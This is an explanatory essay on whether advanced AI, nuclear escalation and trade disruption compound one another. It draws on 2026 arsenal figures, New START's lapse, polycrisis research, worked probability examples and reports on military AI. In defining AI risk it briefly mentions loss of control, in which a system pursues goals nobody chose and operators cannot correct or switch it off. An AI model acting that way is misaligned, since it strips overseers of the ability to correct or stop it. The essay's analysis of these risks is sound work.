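# Whether advanced AI, nuclear risk and trade disruption compound one another

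## The three risks and what compounding means

Advanced artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and the breakdown of international trade could each cause harm on a very large scale. Each has its own specialists and literature. Some researchers and institutions argue that studying them separately is a mistake, because trouble in one area adds to trouble in the others. One risk *compounds* another when it makes the other more likely or more harmful, so that together they pose more danger than they would if they were unconnected.

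People who accept that definition still disagree about the facts. Supporters of the compounding view think that AI, nuclear and trade risks reinforce one another enough to form a single system. Supporters of the shared-cause view think the three rise together mainly because rivalry between great powers drives each of them. Supporters of the separate-risks view think the links are weak, mixed or offsetting, and that it is best for specialists to work on each risk alone. If the compounding view is right, a government's ordinary trade decisions, such as banning the sale of AI chips to a rival, also change the odds of a nuclear war.

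### What each risk covers

Advanced AI means the most capable current general-purpose systems and the stronger ones that developers are trying to build. Harm can come from misuse, when a person uses a working system to do harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or planning a biological one. It can also come from an accident, when a system fails at a task its operators wanted done, or from loss of control, when a system pursues goals that nobody chose for it and its operators cannot correct it or switch it off. Military use can cause harm even when the software does exactly what a general wants, by affecting the balance between armed rivals or leaving them little time to think. These categories overlap, since a military system can also have an accident.

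Nuclear escalation is the growth of a dispute or conventional war until a state uses a nuclear weapon, and then to any further use. A leader might use one deliberately, after misreading an opponent, or in response to a false warning of attack. The definition excludes accidents at power stations and treats the spread of nuclear weapons to new states as a possible cause of escalation, not as the harm itself. The conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came close enough to illustrate the early stages. India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both governments then took steps to stop the fighting from growing.

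Trade and supply chains are disrupted when the flow of goods, materials, energy or components between countries is interrupted and buyers cannot quickly find replacements elsewhere. The cause can be a pandemic, a blocked canal, or government policy such as tariffs, sanctions or export controls (limits on selling certain goods or technology to certain foreign buyers). The damage is worst at a chokepoint, a supplier, route or input that many users depend on and cannot soon replace. Karim Haggag, the director of SIPRI, argues that governments once assumed mutual dependence in trade would bring peace, but now increasingly use trade, technology and supply chains as weapons.

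Trade disruption differs from the other two risks in that it varies widely in scale, some of it is always under way, and most of it kills nobody. Discussions of catastrophe usually treat it as a *risk factor*, a condition that raises the chance of catastrophe from other sources without being the catastrophe itself, as high blood pressure raises the chance of a stroke. Great-power rivalry is also a risk factor, and so is military AI in most accounts of how it could affect nuclear war. Whether something counts as a risk factor depends on which catastrophe is being considered. A collapse of food imports is a risk factor for war, but it is already a catastrophe for the people who go hungry. Calling a condition a risk factor in this sense is a causal claim, so it needs evidence beyond the condition's tendency to appear before disasters.

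### The nuclear position in 2026

Nuclear weapons are the easiest of the three dangers to count. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimated that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. States had deployed about 4,012 warheads with missiles and aircraft, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 of these on high operational alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all the warheads on alert belonged to Russia and the United States.

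The risk of accidental nuclear war depends more on alert levels than on the total number of weapons. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu (2026), some American and Russian forces remain on launch-on-warning status, which means they can fire within minutes of detecting what looks like an attack. A president would have to decide whether to launch before any explosion had confirmed the warning.

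The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year and the deployed force by about 100. Kristensen and Korda attribute part of the rise to a reassessment of what Russia had already deployed, rather than to new weapons. China's arsenal grew from around 600 warheads to 620. China keeps most of them apart from their missiles, though it may have deployed up to 34, apparently to strengthen its second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). Russia and the United States still own about 83% of the usable stockpile.

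Those two countries no longer have a treaty that limits their arsenals. New START, signed in 2010, had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads and 700 missiles and bombers (Africanews, *us russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires*, 2026). Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending implementation (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*). In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing the limits informally for a year. The United States gave no formal answer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

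The immediate loss was therefore mainly of legal limits and information, rather than a change in warhead numbers. The treaty's declarations had provided official data on deployed forces, and Kristensen and Korda now have to work without them. A replacement seems a long way off. American officials want a deal that covers all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, and addresses China's build-up. China's disarmament ambassador said in February that his country would not join disarmament talks at this stage. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names Russia's war in Ukraine and American worry about China's arsenal as key obstacles to extending the limits.

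There has been some progress since. In October President Trump said he was willing to discuss disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping, VietNamNet reported, citing the Russian broadcaster RT. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says the three leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Agreeing on that need does not limit any country's arsenal.

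The wider Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 is still in force but has weakened in practice. Among its 191 parties, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. The parties review the treaty every five years. The 2026 conference, which ended on 22 May, was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The American delegate blamed Iran. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points instead to wording about Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure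 more broadly to the war in Iran and the nuclear powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament.

The drafting history supports that broader reading. By the fourth revision, the text no longer called for a New START successor or for no first use, or mentioned keeping human control over nuclear weapons. Agreement on what was left would have committed the nuclear powers to very little. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out afterwards that the treaty's obligations remain in force. The next review is in 2031.

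### Stresses, triggers and crises

These facts describe the condition of a system that some future crisis will test, but they don't give the probability of nuclear war. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025), a paper from the Cascade Institute in Canada, offers terms for that distinction. It criticizes many published risk rankings for mixing single events with long processes and confusing possible problems with current ones. A bare list of "AI, nuclear war and trade disruption" has the same fault, since it combines a spreading technology, a possible event and a condition that is partly here already.

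Their model has three parts. A stress is a slow pressure that builds over years or decades and weakens a system's ability to recover from shocks. A trigger is a fast event, lasting seconds to weeks, that tips the weakened system over. The crisis is the harmful and unstable period that follows, and it ends when the system settles into its old pattern or a new one. In a forest, drought is a stress and lightning is a trigger. For Covid-19, the trigger was the jump of a virus to humans, which became a pandemic because of existing stresses, including closer contact between people and animals, fast travel and the poor condition of many hospitals. Stresses are more useful to watch than triggers because analysts can measure them over time, while the place and date of a trigger are largely a matter of chance.

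Sorted this way, each of the three risks divides into stresses and triggers. Lawrence and colleagues list the spread of AI among fourteen global stresses. Nuclear arsenals have no entry of their own, but nuclear war appears under the "geopolitical transition" away from American leadership. Trade fragmentation and supply bottlenecks come under economic headwinds. Each stress has matching triggers. For example, the lapse of arms control is a stress on relations between nuclear powers, and a false radar warning during a standoff would be a trigger. In trade, growing dependence on one supplier is a stress, and a sudden export ban is a trigger.

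The model classifies causes but does not test them. After a crisis, almost any unwelcome trend can look like the stress that led to it, and societies are never as static as the idea of a settled pattern implies. Calling AI a stress on world order is a hypothesis about how AI affects relations between states. It still needs a mechanism and evidence that the mechanism operates.

Crises in different systems can become entangled along three pathways:

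- **Common stresses.** One slow pressure weakens several systems at once. An ageing population puts more patients into hospitals and also shrinks the workforce.
- **Domino effects.** A crisis in one system sets off or worsens a crisis in another. Governments spent heavily to carry their economies through the Covid-19 pandemic, and the spending helped to set off inflation.
- **Feedbacks between systems.** The effects travel back to where they began. Nationalist leaders cut economic ties, the economy suffers, and the hardship strengthens the leaders' hold on power.

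A *polycrisis* is a set of crises in several global systems that are causally entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. Writers on the subject count all three pathways (common stresses, domino effects and feedbacks) as entanglement, and some argue that the world is already in a polycrisis. Compounding is narrower because it requires one system to affect another. Domino effects meet that test, as do feedbacks, where the effect returns to the system it came from, but two systems under a common stress may not affect each other at all. Evidence that the world's troubles share a cause can therefore support the claim of a polycrisis without proving that those troubles compound one another.

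### Coincidence, shared cause and compounding in numbers

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that a severe trade collapse and nuclear war each have a 1% chance of happening in any given year.

If the two events are independent, the chance of both happening in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Suppose a trade collapse raises the chance of nuclear war in that year from 1% to 10%. The probability of both happening is then 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is ten times what it would be if the two were independent. This increase is what compounding means here. The overall chance of nuclear war rises much less, because trade collapses are rare. The chance is 1% in 99% of years and 10% in the other 1%, so the average is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 1.09%. If trade collapses were more common, happening in 20% of years,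 the same link would raise the average to 2.8%.

In a shared-cause version of the example, neither danger affects the other, but both are more likely when rivalry between the great powers is high. Rivalry is high in 20% of years, and each danger then has a 4% chance of occurring. In the other 80%, each has a 0.25% chance. Each danger's average annual chance is still 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 1%. But the chance of both occurring in the same year is 0.2 × 0.04² + 0.8 × 0.0025² = 0.0325%, more than three times the 0.01% expected from coincidence alone.

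In a long enough record of this imaginary world, nuclear war would occur in 3.25% of the years with a trade collapse and in just under 1% of the others. Trade collapses do not help to cause these wars, although the record could easily suggest that they do. If governments abolished trade collapses, the chance of nuclear war would stay at 1%. Ending the periods of high rivalry would cut both dangers to 0.25%.

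| Invented case | Both in the same year | Chance of war in a year when trade collapses | Yearly chance of war if trade never collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | 0.01% | 1% | stays at 1% |
| Shared cause | 0.0325% | 3.25% | stays at 1% |
| Compounding | 0.1% | 10% | falls from 1.09% to 1% |

The last column separates the cases. Two risks compound when a change in one brings about a change in the other, and a rise in both during the same decade cannot establish that. The table also leaves out some complications. Rivalry could raise both risks while each also affects the other, and effects may take longer than a year to arrive. One risk can also reduce another. If a trade collapse made governments more cautious and cut the chance of war to 0.1%, the two would coincide in only 0.001% of years. Because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, arguments about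 these links have to rest on mechanisms, partial historical parallels, and experiments in which people or software stand in for governments.

### Likelihood and severity

Besides making another risk more likely, a risk can compound it by making it more harmful when it happens. Suppose each disaster in the invented example does 100 units of harm. If the two are unconnected, the expected harm is 2 units a year. Now suppose they do 300 units of harm when they happen together, instead of 200, because each hampers recovery from the other. If they still coincide only by chance, this adds 0.01 units a year. The likelihood link alone, with war at 10% in years of trade collapse, adds 0.09. Both links together add 0.19, which is more than the sum of their separate effects, because the extra harm occurs ten times as often as it would by chance.

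Even so, the expected total has risen by less than a tenth, from 2 units to 2.19, which a sceptic could fairly call a detail. How much compounding matters depends on how bad the joint disaster is. If the two together did 10,000 units of harm, because societies that could have recovered from either one could not recover from both, then the rare years in which both happen would account for about 10 of the 11.9 units expected each year. Someone who fears a collapse without recovery therefore has reason to care about links between the risks, even if they seem negligible to someone counting average losses.

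The two kinds of effect also differ in timing. A trade collapse can make a war more likely only if it comes first, but it can make a war deadlier in either order, because the war may itself cut the shipping that would have brought food to survivors. A remedy may also address one effect and not the other. Grain reserves would do little to prevent a war, but they would reduce the death toll whether trade collapsed before the war or because of it.

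## The case that the three form one compounding system

People who hold the compounding view usually make one of two arguments. Polycrisis researchers argue that global systems are connected in ways that now let trouble in one reach the others quickly. Some writers on AI argue that the technology worsens older dangers, including nuclear war. Much of this work also covers climate change, pandemics and cyberattacks, so anyone arguing that AI, nuclear risk and trade disruption compound one another has to pick out the parts that apply to those three.

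### Why shocks travel

Polycrisis researchers think crises arrive together because ships, pipelines, cables, aircraft and payment systems carry trouble from one place to another. They dislike the phrase "perfect storm", which politicians often use for several crises at once, because it implies bad luck that will pass. A crisis can start when those channels deliver something harmful, such as a virus, or stop delivering something people need, such as winter fuel. The channels have also become much busier. The value of world trade in goods grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022, to nearly $25 trillion a year, though inflation accounts for part of the rise. Container traffic through ports more than tripled between 2000 and 2020.

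Connection is most dangerous when the connected parts are similar. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of a field planted with a single crop, which may resist most pests and still be wiped out by one. Before 2007 the world's banks were closely linked and held similar assets, and a local problem with American subprime mortgages nearly brought down the global banking system. A network is also vulnerable if most of its traffic runs through a few hubs, because losing one can disable the whole network. This is why chokepoints matter so much in trade.

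They think dense ties help people learn and innovate until the volume and pace of what flows through a system exceed what its members can handle. That point is hard to locate before a crash, though it is easy to recognise afterwards.

The claim that governments must address such crises as a whole rests on feedback between them. If two crises keep making each other worse, a government may be unable to end either without first ending the other, and a ministry responsible for only one will keep failing for reasons outside its control. Polycrisis researchers think the world is already in this position and that the situation is getting worse. Their list of current crises includes the after-effects of Covid-19, inflation combined with weak growth, unstable food and energy prices, and a contest between authoritarian states and the West that is pulling the American and Chinese economies apart. They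 count the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008–09 as earlier polycrises, but consider the present one more dangerous because the world is more tightly connected and its climate less stable. AI has a smaller place in their account. They expect it to transform the information system, but call the consequences for security unclear.

### A spiral towards mass violence

The same researchers make the feedback between nationalist leaders and economic hardship part of a longer spiral that also includes failing international cooperation. First, inflation, debt or shortages create grievances that help populists win power. The new leaders then weaken the rule of law and blame foreigners and minorities, whom they can also blame for the damage from cutting economic ties.

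The effects spread abroad because governments of this kind tend to withdraw from international institutions. Countries lose mutually beneficial trade, and joint action on climate change falters. More extreme weather drives migrants towards richer countries, where their arrival increases support for nationalism. Later stages of the spiral include attacks on refugees, civil wars, and wars between states over water and food, each of which deepens nationalism and economic turmoil.

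The researchers think the domestic part has operated in seven countries in the past decade: Venezuela, Nicaragua, Russia, Turkey, Zimbabwe, Myanmar and Sri Lanka. These cases suggest that the sequence can happen, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does, because a fair test would also count countries that went through hard times and kept their courts and their trade. The international part is a forecast, and the researchers say it is not inevitable.

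The spiral also leads to mass violence through climate and migration rather than AI or nuclear weapons. Applying it to the present question requires the further assumption that some of the resulting wars would involve nuclear-armed states.

Lawrence and colleagues come closer to joining the three risks. Their table of global stresses lists the systems each stress weakens. The economy and world order are both listed under AI, the shift away from American leadership, and economic headwinds. They expect AI to do its damage through lost jobs, cyberattacks, misinformation, demand for resources, and arms races. If they are right, AI and the breakdown of trade both strain relations between the nuclear powers. That still shows only that the two add to a common stress. They would compound if, for instance, competition over AI led governments to break up trade they would otherwise have kept.

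### AI as the amplifier

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) puts AI at the centre. The federation, an American think tank founded in 1945 by scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project, worked with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and also paid for the project. Between 2025 and 2026 they held six roundtables, on nuclear command and strategic stability, biological risk, cyber operations, military decision-making, AI systems with general human-level abilities, and how these areas interact. None was about trade. More than 300 people attended the project's workshops, but the organisers did not ask them to reach a consensus, so attendance does not imply agreement.

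The report's framework is a formula that American security agencies already use:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the people or organisations that could cause harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the harm that follows. These parts work together. Polio vaccination, for example, left far fewer people open to infection and gave the virus fewer chances to spread, so the overall risk fell sharply even though the virus still exists.

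The Federation of American Scientists argues that AI can increase threat, vulnerability and consequences at once. It can increase the threat by giving states and other attackers new abilities, such as feeding false data to a rival's sensors, and a sufficiently autonomous system might become a threat itself. It can increase vulnerability because operators rely on software whose reasoning they cannot inspect, and may trust it too much. It can worsen the consequences by speeding up events, so that a mistake spreads before anyone corrects it.

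Because the factors multiply, small increases in each produce a larger increase in total risk. If, to use invented figures, AI raised each of the three factors by 10%, total risk would rise by 33% (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.331). If AI instead raised threat and consequence by 50% each but helped defenders halve vulnerability, total risk would rise by only 12.5% (1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.125). The outcome depends on whether defenders gain as much as attackers, and one of the report's main recommendations is to help defensive uses of AI mature first.

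Its authors describe the formula as a rule of thumb. The factors are not independent, because attackers adapt when defences improve, so multiplying them can mislead. The formula also describes only one danger at a time. It can represent AI making nuclear war more likely or more destructive, but it has no term for the effect of nuclear tension on AI, or of a trade collapse on either, so it cannot show that the three form a system.

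On nuclear war, the report proposes four ways military AI could do harm. Officers might misread a software error as a sign of attack, leaders might have less time to think, fighting might spread from cyber or conventional operations to nuclear forces, and governments might take steps they could not reverse. These mechanisms are plausible, but the report acknowledges that there are few if any real cases of AI-supported decisions in or near a nuclear crisis. It describes this lack of cases as a problem for armed forces that want to test their systems, but it is equally a problem for anyone predicting how those systems will affect the risk of war.

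The report cites older incidents instead. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly disregarded a satellite warning of an American attack. The incident shows that warning systems can fail dangerously and that a sceptical officer can catch the failure. It does not show whether AI would make such failures more or less common.

The report is accordingly cautious and often uses "may" and "could". The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026), a short post that looks back on the project, states that AI has already "supercharged" the nuclear threat, but it adds no evidence for this stronger claim.

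*Converging Risks* treats trade mainly as a source of weakness in military AI. Armed forces increasingly depend on commercial data centres, imported components, undersea cables and civilian power grids, all of which an enemy or a supplier could cut off. The evidence for this is more concrete, and includes Iran's targeting of Amazon data centres and suspicious damage to cables in the Baltic Sea. These cases show that the infrastructure behind AI is exposed. Losing it during a crisis might make war more likely, if commanders lost information they relied on, or less likely, if they had to slow down.

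### Harm without superintelligence

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) hypothesize that AI systems already in use, or close to it, could make catastrophes from other sources more likely, and they set out possible causal paths. The case for compounding does not require AI that outperforms people at everything.

The path most directly relevant to nuclear war begins with rivalry between states. American officials come to believe that China will overtake the United States in AI, and a sense of an arms race develops. Cooperation on AI and other matters becomes harder, developers have less reason to spend time on safety, and governments face pressure to build autonomous weapons. Eventually an "AI cold war" could raise the chance of armed conflict and divert money and attention from other dangers. The initial fear need not be accurate,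 because if enough people in government believe in the race, their reactions can produce it.

There is decent evidence for the first step, that governments see themselves as competitors. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen quote an American national commission's warning that the country's technological lead was in danger, and they cite China's 2017 plan for AI development. Official statements like these are good evidence of competition but not that it will end in war, and that later step rests on the argument alone. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also chose not to weigh AI's possible benefits against its harms, so they make a case that AI can add to catastrophic risk but leave open whether it raises the total risk.

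Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. In the more familiar, decisive type, a very powerful system escapes control and does irreversible damage in a single abrupt event. In the accumulative type, AI spreads misinformation, assists cyberattacks, displaces workers and widens surveillance. None of these harms ends civilisation by itself, but over the years they weaken trust, political institutions and economic stability until a fairly modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to the next.

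This is the stress and trigger model with AI harms as the stress. The trigger could be a shock from outside AI, such as a trade embargo or a standoff between nuclear powers. The AI harms compound the shock mostly by making its effects more severe, because a weakened society suffers permanent damage from a crisis that a healthy one would have survived.

Researchers have studied the individual harms extensively, and Kasirzadeh draws on studies of biased software, leaked personal data and false content, among others. The claim that these harms add up to collapse comes from reasoning about how complex systems behave. It also depends on critical thresholds, which Kasirzadeh leaves for other work to set. Without some estimate of where a threshold lies, twenty years of AI harms with no collapse would be compatible with both a society close to breaking and one that was coping well.

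### What the World Economic Forum's survey adds

Trade is far more prominent in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. Respondents to its risk survey ranked geoeconomic confrontation first, both for the immediate future and over the next two years. The term covers the use of tariffs, sanctions, investment limits and similar tools against other countries. The risk rose eight places in the two-year ranking. State-based armed conflict fell from first the year before to second on the immediate list, and ranked fifth over two years. Disruption of an important supply chain rose three places in the two-year ranking, but only to 19th.

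The World Economic Forum also asks respondents which risks affect which others. They named five that geoeconomic confrontation would affect most in the next two years: state-based armed conflict, an economic downturn, broken supply chains, shortages of natural resources, and the control of vital materials and technology by a few owners. From such answers and its own analysis, the Forum concludes that economic confrontation and armed conflict are closely linked, and that a worsening of one affects the other.

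The report suggests two mechanisms. Governments that fear being cut off from critical minerals may rush to stockpile them, which could bring military pressure on the countries that have them. Confrontation also damages trust in international rules. Once governments expect the rules to fail, they have less to lose by taking hostile action, which reduces trust further. To support the second mechanism, the report notes that World Trade Organization members now file roughly a third as many cases as they did before its appeals body stopped working in 2019. The drop is a sign of institutional decline, but it doesn't establish a connection with war, and the loss of the appeals body may itself explain why countries file fewer cases.

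A separate survey asks business executives to rank the risks to their own countries. In countries where they rank geoeconomic confrontation highly, they also tend to worry about supply chains. This could be because tariff wars disrupt supplies, or because executives in exporting countries have good reason to worry about both.

The Forum's findings on confrontation apply less directly to AI and nuclear weapons. The report lists AI and chips among the sectors that governments have recently sanctioned, and it mentions AI-enabled weapons as a new danger. Its category of state-based armed conflict is much broader than nuclear escalation, so a high ranking for that category is not a forecast of nuclear war.

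Set side by side, the sources assert links in several directions, with support of very different kinds.

| Link | Who asserts it | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes nuclear or great-power war more likely | Federation of American Scientists; Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Proposed mechanisms, older false alarms, official statements about an AI race |
| AI weakens economies and political institutions | Kasirzadeh; Lawrence and colleagues | Research on smaller harms, with an argument about their combined effect |
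| Rivalry over technology leads to trade restrictions | World Economic Forum | A list of sectors under sanctions |
| Economic confrontation makes armed conflict more likely | World Economic Forum | Survey answers and proposed mechanisms |
| Economic confrontation disrupts supply chains | World Economic Forum | Survey answers and matching worries among executives |
| Loss of components, power or cables weakens military AI | Federation of American Scientists | Attacks on data centres and damage to cables |

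None of this evidence measures how much any link changes the chance that a state will use a nuclear weapon.

### Perceived links and real ones

One objection to the Forum's findings is that a survey records only what people believe. Respondents who have read for months that trade wars lead to shooting wars may well say that one causes the other. A risk can also rise in the ranking because it has been in the news. Well-informed opinion still has some value where direct evidence is scarce, but agreement among people who read the same newspapers is not independent confirmation.

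Polycrisis researchers, who are generally sympathetic to the idea of linked risks, have made similar complaints about earlier editions. They thought the Forum's network diagrams showed which risks respondents expected to appear together, but not whether one caused another. The diagrams also left out cases where one risk makes another less likely, and showed only a single moment. The choice of respondents mattered too, since scientists asked about the same risks in other surveys generally rated them as more likely and more harmful than the Forum's respondents had.

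Lawrence and colleagues extend the criticism to annual risk reports in general, arguing that nearly all of them explain poorly how the threats they list cause one another. They propose putting less effort into ranking possible events and more into tracking the slow stresses behind them. For each of their fourteen stresses, they describe what drives it and how it weakens several systems, and identify data that would show whether it is getting stronger.

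They also set a test for what counts as a stress: recovery from shocks should take longer or cost more as the stress grows. For trade, this would mean measuring how long manufacturers take to find new suppliers after an export ban, and whether that time is growing, instead of asking executives about their fears. For AI, it would require evidence that institutions recover more slowly from shocks as the technology spreads. Findings from either test could count against the compounding view, which a survey of perceptions cannot do.

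The remedy also has weaknesses. Lawrence and colleagues took their list of stresses from existing risk reports, so it may repeat some of the blind spots they criticize. Recovery times are easier to measure for ports and factories than for relations between nuclear powers, where serious crises are rare and each is different. Tracking stresses is also better suited to finding common causes than to proving that trade disruption, AI and nuclear danger make one another worse.

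## The case for a shared cause and the case for separate risks

Writers most often propose rivalry between great powers as the common cause. On this account, the United States and China hurry to build advanced AI, strengthen their arsenals and restrict each other's trade, all because each fears what the other would do with a lead. Other sceptics go further and doubt that the three risks have much to do with one another.

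### One rivalry, three results

International-relations scholars explain many arms races by the security dilemma. No world government protects states, so each arms itself to be safe, and its neighbours, who cannot be sure of its intentions, arm in reply. The same reasoning applies to AI once governments expect it to bring military power. It can also explain trade disruption, even though both sides profit from trade, because a government that fears a future war minds if its rival profits more and can spend the gains on weapons. If the fear is strong enough, the government will give up some income to hold the rival back, probably by first restricting trade in goods with military uses, such as advanced chips.

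The fear is likely to be worst when one power is catching up with another. Graham Allison and Robert Gilpin found that major war has accompanied such shifts more often than not. The count depends on which past contests a historian includes, and nearly all of them came before nuclear weapons.

RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also starts from competition between the United States and China. The collection covers AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work, and its contributors consider whether such AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive power more widely available. If it mainly armed small groups, peace between Washington and Beijing would remove less of the danger than supporters of the shared-cause view expect.

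The Cold War is the obvious precedent for a shared cause. The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union led them to build tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, sped up work on rockets and computers, and prompted Western governments to restrict technology exports to the Soviet bloc. That rivalry can explain both the warheads and the export restrictions without either having caused the other.

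### Ord's estimate of what great-power war adds

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much great-power war contributes to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. He treats great-power war as a risk factor and measures it by how much lower the total risk would be without it. He guesses that if we knew for certain that the great powers would not fight one another in the next hundred years, about a tenth of the existential risk would disappear.

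Toby Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, a figure that 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* also reports. A tenth of that is one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points.

Most of the 1.7 percentage points cannot come from nuclear weapons. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in 1,000, or 0.1 points. Even if every nuclear war were between great powers, roughly 1.6 points would have to come from other sources. His largest estimate, one in ten, is for AI that does not share human aims, so part of the remainder presumably comes from arms races that crowd out safety work.

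These are one careful person's guesses, and other guesses vary widely. *Great power conflict*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers addressing global problems, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century between 0.05% and 2%, a fortyfold range.

Ord's reasoning supports the shared-cause view by tracing several dangers to hostility between great powers. It doesn't settle the matter, because supporters of the compounding view expect AI competition and broken trade to lead to war. His estimate covers the effects of great-power war but not its causes, and it includes no separate figure for trade.

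In his later assessment, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from nuclear war had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race. Over the same period, he thought the risk from climate change was falling, thanks to progress on carbon emissions and better knowledge of how strongly the climate responds to them. We would expect this split if great-power rivalry drives some global risks and barely affects others. It fits less well with the view that the world's crises all make one another worse.

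### If rivalry eased

The shared-cause view is testable. If it is right, easing the rivalry between Washington and Beijing should lower all three risks, while fixing one alone should do little for the other two. For example, if Washington lifted its controls on chip exports but trusted Beijing no more than before, both governments would still want better AI and a safer arsenal than the other.

The end of the Cold War fits the case for a shared cause. Thomas Homer-Dixon of the Cascade Institute writes in Vox's *Why so much is going wrong at the same time* that it allowed the norms and institutions behind global trade to spread, and that rivalry between the United States and China is now weakening them. Nuclear arsenals also shrank, from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to fewer than a fifth of that today. So nuclear danger and trade barriers both fell as hostility did. But this is only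 one case, and the Soviet Union's collapse complicates it, because a bankrupt state might have cut its arsenal even if hostility had continued.

New START's limits on US and Russian nuclear weapons, in force from 2011 until February 2026, offer some evidence that the risks are separate. During those years Russia seized Crimea and then invaded the rest of Ukraine, Western governments cut off much of their trade with Russia, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Limiting one danger evidently did not stop the others from growing. Someone who favours the compounding view can fairly answer that they might have grown faster without the limits.

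Rivalry between great powers may explain the trend in all three risks, but it leaves much of each risk unexplained. In 2025 the United States put tariffs on Canada, Japan and the European Union, which are not its military rivals. AI companies in the same country race one another for customers and would do so even without Chinese competition. India and Pakistan came close to a nuclear crisis over their own dispute.

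Another candidate for a common cause is global capitalism. Homer-Dixon reports that critics on the left consider it the real driver and think talk of entangled crises distracts from it. This is at least plausible for AI and trade, since companies seeking profit built both the AI industry and the long supply chains that now look fragile, but it's a poor explanation of why China is adding warheads.

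### Whether rivalry is only a cause

A deeper problem for the shared-cause view is that rivalry can change in response to the risks it causes. A government that is shut out of the chip market, or faces new missiles, may become more hostile. In that case, the AI race, the arms build-up and the trade restrictions all intensify the rivalry that drives them, and easing any one would help with the others after all. The shared-cause view would then become the compounding view, with each risk worsening the others by increasing rivalry.

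To distinguish a shared cause from compounding, a supporter of the shared-cause view has to show that rivalry comes mostly from something other than these risks, such as a shift in economic weight or a territorial dispute like the one over Taiwan. This may be true, but outside causes and the risks themselves probably both contribute to rivalry, and no one has a good way to measure how much.

Events that change one of the three risks for reasons unrelated to rivalry could help to tell the views apart. Examples include a ship blocking a canal, a pandemic closing factories, or researchers happening upon a much better way to train AI. The effects should spread to the other two risks if the risks drive one another, but not if rivalry drives all three, just as abolishing trade collapses left the chance of war unchanged in the invented shared-cause example.

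### Critics of the polycrisis idea

Supporters of the separate-risks view doubt that the risks move together enough to need a common cause to explain them. Much of their case comes from the argument over "polycrisis" that followed the World Economic Forum's January 2023 meeting in Davos, where the word became fashionable.

Some of the objection is psychological. News outlets report bad events more readily than good ones, and people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They are also quick to see connections between barely related things. A diagram of the world's troubles always has room for another arrow, and the arrow looks the same whether the effect it represents is large, tiny or imaginary. If the crises are only loosely connected, one may ease while another worsens, much as investments in a mixed portfolio can have good and bad years at different times.

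*Are we headed toward a “polycrisis”?* (Drezner 2023) gives two examples of one crisis partly relieving another. Harsh Covid lockdowns slowed China's economy in 2022, and weak Chinese demand helped to keep worldwide inflation from getting worse. Russia cut energy exports to Europe in retaliation for European support of Ukraine, but a mild autumn and winter, which Drezner thinks climate change probably helped to produce, left Europeans with plenty of fuel.

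Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, also finds a flaw in the polycrisis researchers' logic. They say global systems are so complex that nobody can predict how a shock in one will affect the rest, yet they assume the effects will mostly be harmful. Drezner argues that this assumption is premature if the effects are that hard to predict. He notes that the researchers admitted crises might ease one another and simply judged it less likely.

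This is a good point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't settle the direction of any given link. Two lucky cases don't show that luck is typical. And it is possible to know a lot about one link even if events in general are unpredictable. For example, an engineer may be unable to forecast the national economy but still know that a data centre will stop when its power fails.

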